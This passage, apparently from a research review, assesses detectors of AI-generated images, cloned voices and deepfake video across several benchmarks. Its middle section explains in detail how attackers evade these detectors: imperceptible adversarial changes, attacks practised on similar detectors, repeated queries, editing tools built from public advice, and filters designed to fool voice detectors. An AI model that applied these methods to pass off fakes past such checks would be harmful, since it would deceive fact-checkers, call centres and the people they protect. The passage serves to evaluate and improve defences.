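The general-purpose models still led after labels and captions were cropped out, catching 51% of these 126 fakes on average, compared with 27% for the visual detectors. Part of the remaining lead may come from memory, because fact-checkers had already published articles about many of the images, and a model may have seen the picture or the article in training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not measure it. A model that relies on such memories would do worse on new fakes, and knowledge of the event would help least when the event has just happened.

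### Edited photos and their originals

For 20 of the edited images, Yu and colleagues also had the original photograph. They counted a pair as correct only if the detector flagged the edited image but not the original. Random guessing on each image would get five of the 20 pairs right on average.

Gemini got eight pairs right and Kimi got seven. Among the visual detectors, DDA did best with five, and PE-518 got none. A majority of the 24 detectors accepted both versions in 17 of the pairs. No detector got the pair with the vanished vehicles right.

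The detectors' scores add little information to their decisions. DDA, DRCT and CO-SPY each gave the edit a higher score than the original in 14 of the 20 pairs. A detector that scored images at random would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and ten detectors were tested, so these three results are weak evidence that the scores distinguish edits from originals. Twenty pairs are also too few to rank the detectors.

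Edits are difficult to detect because most of the picture still comes from a camera. Some detectors may not process the changed part at all. DDA, for example, processes only the central 336 by 336 pixels of an image. That is about 12% of a 1,200 by 800 pixel photo, so DDA would miss an edit near the edge.

### Objections to the benchmark

Nearly half of the images in WildAIGC-Bench are fake, which is surely not true of the pictures an editor checks. Yu and colleagues say that their collection method set this balance. The balance does not affect balanced accuracy, AUROC or either error rate, but, as with morphs, most alarms would be false if fakes were rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were fake, Gemini would flag about 60 fakes and 155 genuine photographs, and B-Free would flag about 36 fakes and 310 genuine photographs.

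The choice of photographs is a more serious weakness. Two broadcasters' websites supplied 378 of the 638 photographs, and all 638 were clean files, whereas many fakes came from screenshots and reposts. The reported false-alarm rates may therefore be lower than they would be for ordinary pictures on social media. The difference in processing could also distort the AUROC, for instance if a detector scores heavily compressed files as more likely to be genuine.

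To check whether a few large sources had driven the results, Yu and colleagues recalculated balanced accuracy with equal weight for every source page. The average fell to about 56% for the visual detectors and 70% for the general-purpose models, so the gap between them hardly changed. With this weighting, the visual detector B-Free scored slightly higher than the weakest general-purpose model, which had beaten every visual detector when all images were weighted equally.

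Another objection is that the benchmark contains only fakes that somebody has exposed, which could bias the results in either direction. The fakes that nobody has caught may be better made, which would make the benchmark too easy. But fact-checkers concentrate on pictures that have fooled people, and these are probably harder to detect than the average AI image. Relying on watermark findings may also over-represent generators that add watermarks. The results are best read as applying to fakes that became news, which are also the ones a newsroom most needs to catch.

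Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, also collected images from fact-checking articles, so their set has the same bias. They automatically gathered 2,884 AI images from 2025, and a manual check of 300 put the precision of the labels at about 92%. Such images are still useful for training. Retraining two detectors on them, together with small samples from 19 recent generators, raised the detectors' average accuracy by 8 and 9 percentage points.

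### Training on harder fakes

Collecting examples from every new generator is slow and expensive. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) try to get more varied images from a single generator. They argue that detectors fail partly because they are never trained on the many kinds of image that a generator can make but rarely produces with ordinary prompts and settings.

Their method, PROBE, first adjusts the generator so that it fools the detector. For each image *x*, the adjustment aims to make the following quantity small:

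$$-\log\bigl(1-p(\text{fake}\mid x)\bigr)+\lambda\, d(x,x_0)$$

The first term is small when the detector classifies *x* as real. The second measures how different *x* looks from *x*₀, the picture that the unadjusted generator makes from the same prompt and starting noise. Without the second term, the generator could fool the detector with implausible pictures. Cao and colleagues then train the detector further on 20,000 of the resulting images and as many real ones, mixed with the original training data.

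PROBE raised average balanced accuracy across seven benchmarks from 63.5% to 78.1% for a detector based on ResNet-50, an older type of network, and from 87.4% to 93.9% for one based on DINOv2. B-Free averaged 89.3% and DDA 88.1% on the same benchmarks. Most of the gain came from the difficulty of the new images. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary images from the same generator raised the ResNet-50 detector's average by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 13.1 for PROBE.

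The gains depend on how closely an unseen generator resembles the explored one. The ResNet-50 version stayed at chance on BigGAN, whose images have a grid-like frequency pattern that the PROBE images lack. The DINOv2 version reached 95% on BigGAN but only 67% on FLUX. The averages may be somewhat too high, because Cao and colleagues checked accuracy on all their datasets after each round of training and used the results to decide when to stop.

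PROBE was not tested on WildAIGC-Bench, and good results on older benchmarks do not reliably predict good results there. On the three benchmarks that both studies use (Synthbuster, Chameleon and SynthWildX), the DINOv2 version of PROBE averages 93.5%. PE-518 averages 95.5% on the same three, yet it caught fewer than a quarter of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench. PROBE's extra training images are also generated from scratch, so they do not teach a detector to find a small edit in a real photograph. The same procedure could perhaps be applied to an editing model, with the original photographs as the genuine examples.

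## Image detectors facing people who try to evade them

Many of the fakes in WildAIGC-Bench were screenshots or reposts, but the people who shared them probably weren't trying to evade a detector. Someone who is trying will look for changes to the image that the detector handles badly, and how often that works depends on what the person knows. Some evaders have only public advice. Others can submit pictures and see whether the detector labels them "real" or "fake", or can practise on a similar detector. A few know every detail of the detector they want to evade.

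Research on the problem goes back to *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020). Carlini and Farid tested a picture from a website of generated faces, which a 17-year-old had used as the profile picture of an invented candidate for the US Congress. Twitter had verified the candidate's account. The ProGAN-trained detector from 2019 rated the picture 87% fake. After Carlini and Farid made changes too small to see, the detector rated it 99% real.

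On a large collection of real and generated images, that detector had an AUROC of 0.97, and it stayed above 0.94 after compression and blurring. With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid reduced its AUROC to 0.0005. Without access, they developed their attack on a weaker detector of their own, which had an AUROC of 0.85, and still reduced the target's AUROC to 0.22, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

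### Public advice only: WildFakeToolBench

*WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people without expertise could evade detectors. Li and colleagues gathered advice from 220 public sources, such as forums and photography blogs, and used a language model to turn it into 156 image-processing tools. They used no detector output in designing the tools. They then ran the tools on 105 images from five generators and tested six detectors on the results.

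For each tool and image, a language model chose five settings in advance, from very light to very strong. Li and colleagues discarded any processed version that differed too much from the original by a standard similarity measure. They counted a success if the detector labelled at least one remaining version real. The success rates below cover only the images the detector had caught before processing.

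| Detector | Caught before processing, of 105 | Best tool, % | Average tool, % | Best of six standard distortions, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 101 | 45.54 | 3.22 | 6.93 |
| SIDA-13B | 99 | 25.25 | 4.84 | 12.12 |
| FakeShield | 64 | 46.88 | 11.60 | 39.06 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 72 | 66.67 | 21.87 | 33.80 |
| CommForensics | 48 | 95.83 | 21.77 | 41.67 |
| AIDE | 85 | 100.00 | 23.10 | 55.29 |

Against FakeVLM, the best tool succeeded on 45.54% of images and the average tool on 3.22%. The average better predicts the success of an evader who has public advice but no access to the detector, because that person cannot tell which of the 156 tools works best. The 3.22% figure counts a success if any of a tool's five settings works. Someone who posted a single version, chosen at random, would succeed about 0.6% of the time if only one of the five versions passes whenever a tool succeeds, and up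 to about 3.2% if more of them do.

The success rates also don't show how weak some detectors were to begin with. CommForensics caught only 48 of the 105 images before any processing, and the best tool got 46 of those past it. FakeVLM caught 101, and the best tool against it also got 46 through. An evader who processed only the images each detector caught would therefore get 103 of the 105 past CommForensics and 50 past FakeVLM.

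FakeVLM's 101 catches should also be read with caution. This test included no genuine photographs, so it could not measure false alarms, and FakeVLM flagged half of the genuine photographs in WildAIGC-Bench.

### Yes-or-no answers from the detector

An evader who can see the detector's answers can keep trying. To estimate how well this could work, Li and colleagues took the two best tools against each of five detectors, a pool of eight in all, and tried every combination. Eight tools have 255 combinations, and five settings for each gave up to 1,275 versions of every image. For each of the six detectors, more than 80% of the images had at least one version that evaded detection. FakeVLM, which had stopped the average tool 97% of the time, missed at least one version of every image. SIDA-13B did best, catching every version of 18 of its 99 images.

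These figures describe a worst case, as Li and colleagues point out, because an image counts as lost if even one of its 1,275 versions passes. The researchers also chose the eight tools by their results on the same 105 images, so the pool would probably do less well on new images.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly the number of tries affects the result. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

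$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. With 1,275 tries, a 0.13% chance per try would reach SIDA-13B's 82%. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries.

Real tries are not independent, however. Submitting the same file twice normally gets the same answer, and two similar edits will often fail for the same reason. Some images are also harder to get past a detector than others. Suppose half of them have a 6% chance on each try and the other half have no chance. The average is still 3%, but 50 tries now succeed on about 48% of the images instead of 78%. If 3% of the images always pass and the rest never do, 50 tries succeed no more often than one. But an evader who sees the detector's answers can drop the methods that fail and do better than independent tries would.

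Sometimes the evader can switch to a different picture. The invented candidate needed a believable face, and any of thousands would have worked. Carlini and Farid calculate that if a detector catches 90% of generated faces, a person needs to upload ten on average to get one through. This also assumes that each face has an independent chance of being caught. If the detector reliably recognises traces of the generator, it will probably catch the next face from the same generator too.

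In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic attacker, who could query the detector up to 500 times per image and use its output to guide changes to the image. The average AUROC of four academic detectors fell from 0.875 to between 0.65 and 0.74. (This is a range because some averages differ between the paper's tables.) Mavali and colleagues think more queries would have made the attack stronger.

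### A similar detector to practise on

The same four detectors did far worse against an attacker who never queried the target. Mavali and colleagues prepared altered images using three of the detectors and tested them on the fourth. With the strongest attack, the average AUROC was at most 0.02. Heavy blurring, shrinking and compression afterwards, to imitate severe treatment online, only weakened the attack. The AUROC rose to between 0.28 and 0.44, compared with 0.67 for unaltered images after the same treatment.

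These four detectors were all trained on images from the same version of Stable Diffusion, and two used CLIP. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) show in *RAID* that attacks transfer much better between similar detectors. An attack designed against one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUROC of other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78% of its original value, but reduced that of two detectors built on an older type of network by no more than 5.5%.

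Practising on several kinds of detector at once removed most of that protection. Eddoubi and colleagues used six detectors to attack a seventh, and its AUROC fell by between 55% and 98%, whichever type it was. They then released 216,000 images altered with all seven, so that developers could test other detectors. Five independently trained detectors gave very mixed results at the middle strength of attack:

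| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 |

DDA ranked first of the five detectors on unaltered images but fourth on altered ones, so a detector's accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to its accuracy on altered ones.

In both studies, the researchers also altered the genuine photographs to make them look fake. Somebody who only wants to pass off a generated image has no reason to do that, so an evader would lower the AUROC by less than these figures suggest. For example, in a small test on 200 images, Mavali and colleagues reduced the average AUROC of HIVE, a commercial detector, from 0.989 to 0.766. On one of the two image collections, at its recommended threshold, HIVE still caught 82% of the altered fakes but accepted only 69% of the altered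 genuine photographs, so an attack like this is more useful for discrediting a real picture than for passing off a fake one.

Some newer detectors hold up well at this level. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents DTS-Det, which models how fine textures in one part of a picture relate to those in the whole. It caught 88.1% of fakes altered with the help of other detectors and 81.6% at the strongest setting, about 15 percentage points more than the next best detector. The paper calls its attacks "adaptive" at one point, but the attackers could neither inspect nor query DTS-Det. Wang and colleagues say they did not test attacks optimised against it, so its performance against a better-informed attacker is unknown.

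### Full knowledge of the detector

Attackers with full knowledge of a detector have beaten nearly every standard detector that researchers have tried. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of their seven detectors directly, and every detector's AUROC fell to 0.05 or below at the middle attack strength.

Detectors based on image reconstruction seemed like they might be different because they use another kind of evidence. They run a picture through part or all of an image generator to produce a copy, then measure how much the copy differs from the original. Generators usually reproduce generated images more accurately than photographs, so a small difference suggests a fake.

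*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, with four generators, using 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for each generator. An attack with full knowledge of the detector reversed almost every answer, bringing accuracy close to 0% for all twelve pairs of detector and generator.

When the attacker knew neither the method nor the generator behind the training data, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues found that the detectors tended to give every picture the same label rather than labelling at random. Either behavior produces about 50% accuracy on a balanced set. An evader benefits if that label is "real", but if it is "fake", the detector catches every generated image and is useless because it also flags every real one.

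Attackers have full knowledge of some reconstruction detectors almost by default. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, studied detectors that have no trained classifier and rely instead on a generator's autoencoder, the component that compresses a picture into a short code and expands it again. Anyone can download an open generator's autoencoder, and someone who made a fake with that generator already has it.

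Demchenko and colleagues altered only the fakes. The AUROC of all three detectors fell to 0.5 or below once the changes reached 3 or 4 brightness levels out of 255. The test used 300 fakes and 100 genuine photographs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. Fakes from a company's closed generator may be harder to disguise, because the evader does not have its autoencoder.

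### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The most direct reply is to train the detector on attacked images. In each round of training, the developer finds the small change δ that causes the detector the most trouble on each image, then adjusts the detector's settings θ to cope with it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

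Here *L* measures the detector's error on an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and ε limits the size of the change. Jiang and colleagues tried this with the two reconstruction methods that have a trainable classifier. The table shows percent accuracy after training.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unaltered | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 23.1 |
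| FLUX | 85.6 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 90.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 27.9 |
| VQDM | 76.4 | 3.4 | 75.5 | 38.5 |

DIRE became worse on ordinary images and gained almost nothing in return. LaRE² did very well on FLUX but remained below 50% on the other three generators. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the attack's effect was relative to the detector's measurements. This ratio was about 0.9 for DIRE, so the attack nearly obscured the evidence. It was lower for LaRE², so the classifier still had something to learn from.

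Cleaning the images before checking them worked no better. Jiang and colleagues partly regenerated each image to remove the attacker's changes, but accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. The cleaning also removed the small differences that the detectors measure. On unaltered images, it reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE and to little better than guessing for the other two detectors.

Mavali and colleagues had more success with UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector from 2023. They replaced its CLIP network with a version trained to give stable results when an image changes slightly. Under their strongest attack, the detector's AUROC rose from almost zero to between 0.72 and 0.76, but on unaltered images it fell from 0.914 to 0.844. However, they reused their earlier attacks, which were not designed for the new network. An attacker who practised on that network would probably do better, though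 how much better has not been measured.

Limiting queries helps against people who rely on trial and error. In the simple example with a 3% chance of success per try, an evader has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 78% chance in fifty. A limit does little against someone who practises on other detectors. Mavali and colleagues tested only 200 images on HIVE because its free website limits queries, but the limit did not protect HIVE because they had prepared the images on other detectors. An evader who knows about the limit can also save the queries for the most promising versions.

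Hiding the scores has a similar weakness. Without them, an evader can't see whether a failed attempt came close, which makes it harder to find a version that passes. But when Li and colleagues gave their hypothetical evader only the labels "real" and "fake", more than 80% of the images still had a version that passed. Keeping the detector secret doesn't stop someone from practising on similar ones. Carlini and Farid argue that a defence is only worth having if it works against people who know about it.

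Combining different types of detectors looks more promising. A change that fools CLIP-based detectors often doesn't fool other types, so an evader who expects one type may fail against a mixture. But an evader who knows about the mixture can practise on all the types together, as Eddoubi and colleagues did to get past every type they tried. Treating a picture as AI-generated when any one detector flags it also adds false alarms, as it did on WildAIGC-Bench.

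For reconstruction detectors, adding more autoencoders of the same kind didn't help. Demchenko and colleagues combined three, and attacks aimed at only one of them still worked. Adding a different kind of evidence helped one detector, RDD, which has an optional second score based on how well the generator's diffusion process can restore the image. This score became more accurate as the attack grew stronger, because the attack pushed the fakes away from the images the generator normally makes. It helped considerably against one of the two attacks and much less against the other. Neither attack was designed to evade the second score, so the result does not show how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

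### Why passing a fixed list of distortions is not enough

Developers often test detectors on images altered by compression, blur, resizing and random noise. An evader looks for changes that these tests leave out, which is how the 2019 detector could withstand compression and blur but still fail under attack.

Random noise is a particularly poor substitute for an attack. At equal maximum strength, Eddoubi and colleagues found that noise reduced the average AUROC by 10% to 16% of its original value, while the attack reduced it by 65% to 87%. Real detectors are complicated, but a simplified one has the same weakness and shows the reason for it. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of all the pixel values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Random changes push the score up in some places and down in others, so they mostly cancel out. Changes made with knowledge of the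 weights can all push the score the same way. For *d* values, they move the score about √*d* times as far as typical random changes of the same size, or about 443 times as far for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values.

Ordinary editing can also reveal gaps in a list of test attacks. The strongest of six standard distortions got 6.93% of images past FakeVLM, so a developer who had tested only those six would have reported that the detector resisted each one at least 93% of the time. Sixteen of the tools that Li and colleagues built from public advice got more images past the detector than that distortion did. Their collection of 156 tools is now a fixed list too, and a developer could train a detector on all of them and get an excellent score without making it any harder to fool in other ways.

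Eddoubi and colleagues describe their benchmark as "necessary, not sufficient". Failing it reveals a weakness, but a detector that passes may still fail against an attack designed to evade that detector. A stronger test gives attackers the finished detector, including its defences, and lets them try to evade it. The results should include the number of tries and queries they needed, and the false-alarm rate on genuine photographs at the same threshold. Defences for image classifiers in general have done badly in such tests. According to Carlini and Farid, researchers had shown by 2020 that almost all of them were ineffective.

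An alternative is to add heavy random noise to each picture before classifying it, which lets researchers prove mathematically that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Carlini and Farid suggested trying this on detectors of generated images. The guarantee wouldn't cover larger edits, including many in WildFakeToolBench, and the noise could hide the faint traces that a detector needs.

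Defenders can also benefit from waiting, because the maker of a fake cannot adjust a copy that is already online, and a detector trained months later may recognise it. Carlini and Farid think this gives fact-checkers an advantage when they review old news photographs. It helps social networks less, because most people who will ever see a post see it within hours.

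## Cloned voices and deepfake video

A call centre has to decide whether to trust a caller during the call, so it cannot wait for a better detector. The caller may be using text-to-speech software that imitates a customer's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, or voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. Video fakes include swapped faces, lips altered to match new words, and scenes generated from scratch.

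### Fakes that circulated in 2024

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site popular with journalists, and from X posts flagged by Community Notes. They cover 52 languages and 88 websites. Users often submitted items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a random sample of online media.

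Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources, looking for fact-checks and examining details such as lip movements. They excluded items they could not classify. When a voice had no traceable source, they labelled it fake only if it had suspicious features and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. This rule somewhat inflates the commercial detectors' audio results.

The table gives the AUROC of nine open-source detectors. The last column shows results after Chandra and colleagues retrained each detector on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the other 40%.

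| Medium | Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Image | UnivFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Image | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
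| Image | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Before retraining, the detectors' average AUROC fell by 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper reports a 50% fall for video, but its figures work out to 41%. A detector whose AUROC falls by half from near 1 does about as well as guessing.

As in the earlier image tests, some detectors flagged genuine material as fake and others missed fakes. P3 flagged every audio clip as fake, UnivFD flagged 99% of the genuine images, and NPR missed 71% of the fake ones.

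Retraining recovered about 80% of the lost AUROC for audio, 39% for video and only 5% for images. The paper also gives a higher figure for the retrained NPR, 0.73, but the lower one fits its text better. Chandra and colleagues attribute the weak image result to having fewer than 1,200 training images. This is plausible, since Ding and colleagues got much better results by retraining an old image detector on about ten times as many.

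Unfamiliar generators explain part of the drop in video detectors' accuracy. Before retraining, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining on a collection that included such videos cut the gap to 5.4%. But the gap for videos with changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Most video detectors check faces for signs of manipulation, and retraining them on a few more examples does not change that.

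The retrained audio detectors were 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mainly because they missed more fakes. Anyone can add music to a cloned voice, and Chandra and colleagues say that makers of fakes often do.

### Commercial detectors and human analysts

Chandra and colleagues also tested 22 commercial detectors. The best accuracy was 89% on audio, 86% on images and 78% on video. Retrained open-source detectors came close on audio (86%) and video (75%), which suggests that much of the commercial advantage comes from better training data. The choice of product mattered a lot for video, where the third-best commercial detector was only 59% accurate.

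Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would be more than 90% accurate, a level no detector reached. They did not measure the analysts' accuracy directly. Instead, their team leader checked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them, depending on the medium. Most disagreements were over whether to call an item "unknown", and at most 2.1% were between "real" and "fake". The estimate could be too high, because two analysts can agree and both be wrong, but the researchers point out that it could also be too low. The analysts could search for the original recording, while the detectors had only the file. The best video detector was probably much less accurate than a careful investigation, and the way the team labelled the clips probably explains part of the apparent near-tie on audio.

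### Synthesis methods withheld from training

The fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 differ from older ones in many ways at once. ASVspoof 5, a 2024 speech challenge, gives more control over what changes. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) divides 32 kinds of attack into eight for training, eight for development and 16 for the final evaluation. The speakers also differ between the three sets, although all the genuine speech comes from volunteers reading audiobooks.

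The eight training attacks are all text-to-speech systems based on neural networks. The evaluation adds voice conversion and an older program, MaryTTS, which joins snippets of recorded speech. Some evaluation attacks are variants of those in the development set, so some are more familiar than others. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in a longer paper also titled *ASVspoof 5*, made the genuine and fake recordings more alike in loudness, length and surrounding silence to keep detectors from relying on those differences.

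The people who made the development and evaluation fakes tuned their software against three stand-in detectors. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also pass the fake speech through a filter designed to deceive a machine. Malafide filters target detectors, and Malacopula filters target systems that recognise a speaker's voice. None of the attackers had access to the detectors entered in the challenge, so the results measure how well attacks tuned against similar detectors carry over to the ones entered.

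Developers could enter under closed rules, using only the challenge's own training data, or under open rules, which also allowed outside data and large pretrained speech models. The best equal error rate was 8.6% under the closed rules and 2.6% under the open ones. Two baseline detectors trained on the challenge data, AASIST and RawNet2, had error rates of 29% and 36%. The open rules barred outside data that shared speakers or recordings with the evaluation, but not data from the same synthesis methods, so the best open entries may have been trained on speech from some of the "unseen" generators.

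In the full analysis by Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), also titled *ASVspoof 5*, the older system MaryTTS was the hardest of the selected attacks to detect under the closed rules, and two recent voice-cloning systems were the easiest. MaryTTS reuses real speech, so its output may contain few of the traces that detectors learn from neural synthesis. Under the open rules, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect, and a ready-made version of the voice-cloning system YourTTS was the hardest.

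Adding Malafide to a fake made it much harder to detect under the closed rules. Under the open rules, attacks with either filter were still generally harder to detect than ordinary fakes, but the difference was much smaller. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a newer detector with an overall error rate of 3.6%. Its error rate was higher on YourTTS, an ordinary public tool (7.7%), than on one attack that used Malacopula to deceive a machine (5.0%). On the cloning system XTTS, it was 0.5%.

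The challenge also exposed a problem with thresholds. The organisers ranked entries by a cost that, in the terms used for other media here, is

$$1.9 \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate}$$

The weight of 1.9 assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that passing a fake is ten times as bad as flagging a genuine recording. Accepting every recording gives a weighted error of 1. The winner under the open rules had a weighted error of 0.075 at the best threshold for the test data, but 1 at the threshold fixed in advance, where it accepted every fake.

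That entry gave each recording a probability of being genuine, between 0 and 1. The fixed threshold of −0.64 was meant for scores on a logarithmic scale, so every score was above it and every recording passed. Converting each probability *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) largely fixes this. For example, 0.1 becomes −2.2, which is below the threshold. The rules did not require this scale, and a competent user would notice the error. But 14 of the 34 entries under the open rules had a cost of 1 at the fixed threshold.

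### What phone lines and compression remove

A digital recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. At 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech, the limit is 8,000 Hz. Phone networks cut this range further and then compress what is left. The table uses the settings of a phone-line test in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026). The bit rate for the original assumes 16 bits per sample.

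| Signal | Frequencies kept | Kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | up to 8,000 Hz | 256 |
| Wideband call (4G or 5G) | 50–7,000 Hz | 13–24 |
| Narrowband call (landline, older mobile, some internet calls) | 300–3,400 Hz | 8–64 |

Speech stays intelligible after this treatment. Speech-recognition software made errors on only 4% to 11% of the words in the narrowband clips. But any trace of synthesis above 3,400 Hz is gone, and the codec, the program that compresses the sound, stores the rest less precisely. MP3 and similar formats drop detail that listeners are unlikely to notice but that detectors may need.

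Neural codecs can leave traces in genuine speech like those in fake speech, because they turn speech into a short code and rebuild the sound with a neural network, much as speech synthesisers do. In ASVspoof 5, the neural codec Encodec was the hardest compression for detectors, whether alone or after MP3, followed by narrowband codecs, which are limited to 8,000 samples a second. The entry described in *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) had an error rate of 1.17% on uncompressed speech but did much worse on MP3 followed by Encodec and on one of the narrowband codecs.

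Better detectors have reduced this weakness. The 2026 detector that averaged a 3.6% error rate had error rates of 2.9% to 3.5% on ten forms of compression, including Encodec, and 4.5% on a simulated phone network. Its error rate varied much more with the synthesis method than with the compression. Training on compressed speech does not always help. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) reports no improvement from doubling the training data by adding randomly compressed copies.

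Video codecs such as H.264 store many frames as changes from neighbouring ones and store fine detail only approximately. This can blur pixel patterns and small inconsistencies between frames. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) tests one detector after applying the same compression to real and fake videos. Even at the strongest of three settings, the detector's AUROC barely changed on one collection and stayed above 0.92 on another. Compression alone need not defeat a video detector. However, a video reposted several times may lose more detail than the test videos, which were compressed once.

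### Current voice and video generators

The best voice detectors now do very well on clean recordings from current generators. Podonos runs a leaderboard that tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half genuine and half from about 25 synthesis systems, including ElevenLabs and F5-TTS. It keeps the labels and the full list of generators private. These are some of the results, in percent, from October 29, 2026.

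| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M (Neural Defend) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| DETECT-World (Resemble AI) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 99.5 |
| Pindrop | 3.7 | 6.2 | 95.1 |
| Hive | 30.5 | 2.4 | 83.5 |
| Reality Defender | 3.6 | 53.7 | 71.3 |
| NII AntiDeepfake (open-source) | 58.6 | 0.4 | 70.5 |
| AST, trained on ASVspoof 5 (open-source) | 17.4 | 69.0 | 56.8 |
| AASIST3, trained on ASVspoof 5 (open-source) | 98.4 | 6.3 | 47.6 |

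Thirteen of the 28 systems were at least 95% accurate. People do much worse at this task. In the listening study *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), they correctly judged 71% of fake voices and 64% of genuine ones.

The leaderboard probably overstates the accuracy of the commercial detectors as a group. Selvarajan and colleagues, who report the results, work for Neural Defend, the company in first place. Most vendors run their own detectors and send Podonos the outputs, and under the current rules they see their result before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos ran only three of the commercial detectors, and two of them, Hive and Reality Defender, were the least accurate commercial entries. Reality Defender's figures also exclude the 17% of clips it rejected.

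The genuine clips are read speech from three well-known public collections, which developers may have used for training. Podonos has prepared phone-line versions of all the clips but has not yet published results for them. ARCAS made three errors in total. If all three were false alarms, its actual false-alarm rate could be from about 0.03% to 0.39%, or roughly 300 to 3,900 false alarms per million genuine calls.

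ARCAS also did well on ASVspoof 5, where *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14%, compared with 2.6% for the 2024 winner. ARCAS caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks. Those attacks date from 2024, so this result does not show how well ARCAS would detect fakes designed to evade it.

Results for video are more uneven. *EA-Swin* (2026) presents a detector that was 98.7% accurate on generators it had trained on, including Veo 3 and Sora 2, and 97.4% accurate on unseen ones. An older detector, D3, was only about 51% accurate on the first group. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.56 for two general video classifiers across 11 generators. A well-designed detector can evidently work on some new video generators, but the EA-Swin result comes from the detector's own developers and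 does not cover the partly altered videos on which detectors did poorly in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

### How long retraining lasts

Chandra and colleagues retrained and tested their detectors on fakes from the same year, so their results show that recent examples help, but not how long the benefit lasts. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that Deepfake-Eval-2024 lacks speech from the newest synthesisers of 2024 and 2025. The ASVspoof organisers warn in their 2025 paper that a detector only a few months old could fail on new technology, but they do not measure this.

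The two detectors on the Podonos leaderboard that had trained on ASVspoof 5 were close to guessing on current voices about two years after the challenge. Their age may be one cause, but AASIST already had an error rate of 29% on the challenge's own evaluation, and AASIST3, a related design, may have been weak from the start. The leaderboard's five releases since May 2026 do not show how detectors age either. Resemble's older detector scored 98.05% in both May and October, which suggests that the clips had not changed.

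Measuring how fast a detector loses accuracy would require retraining a good one, leaving it unchanged, and testing it on new fakes every month. Without such a test, nobody can say whether a call centre needs to retrain its detector every month or every year.

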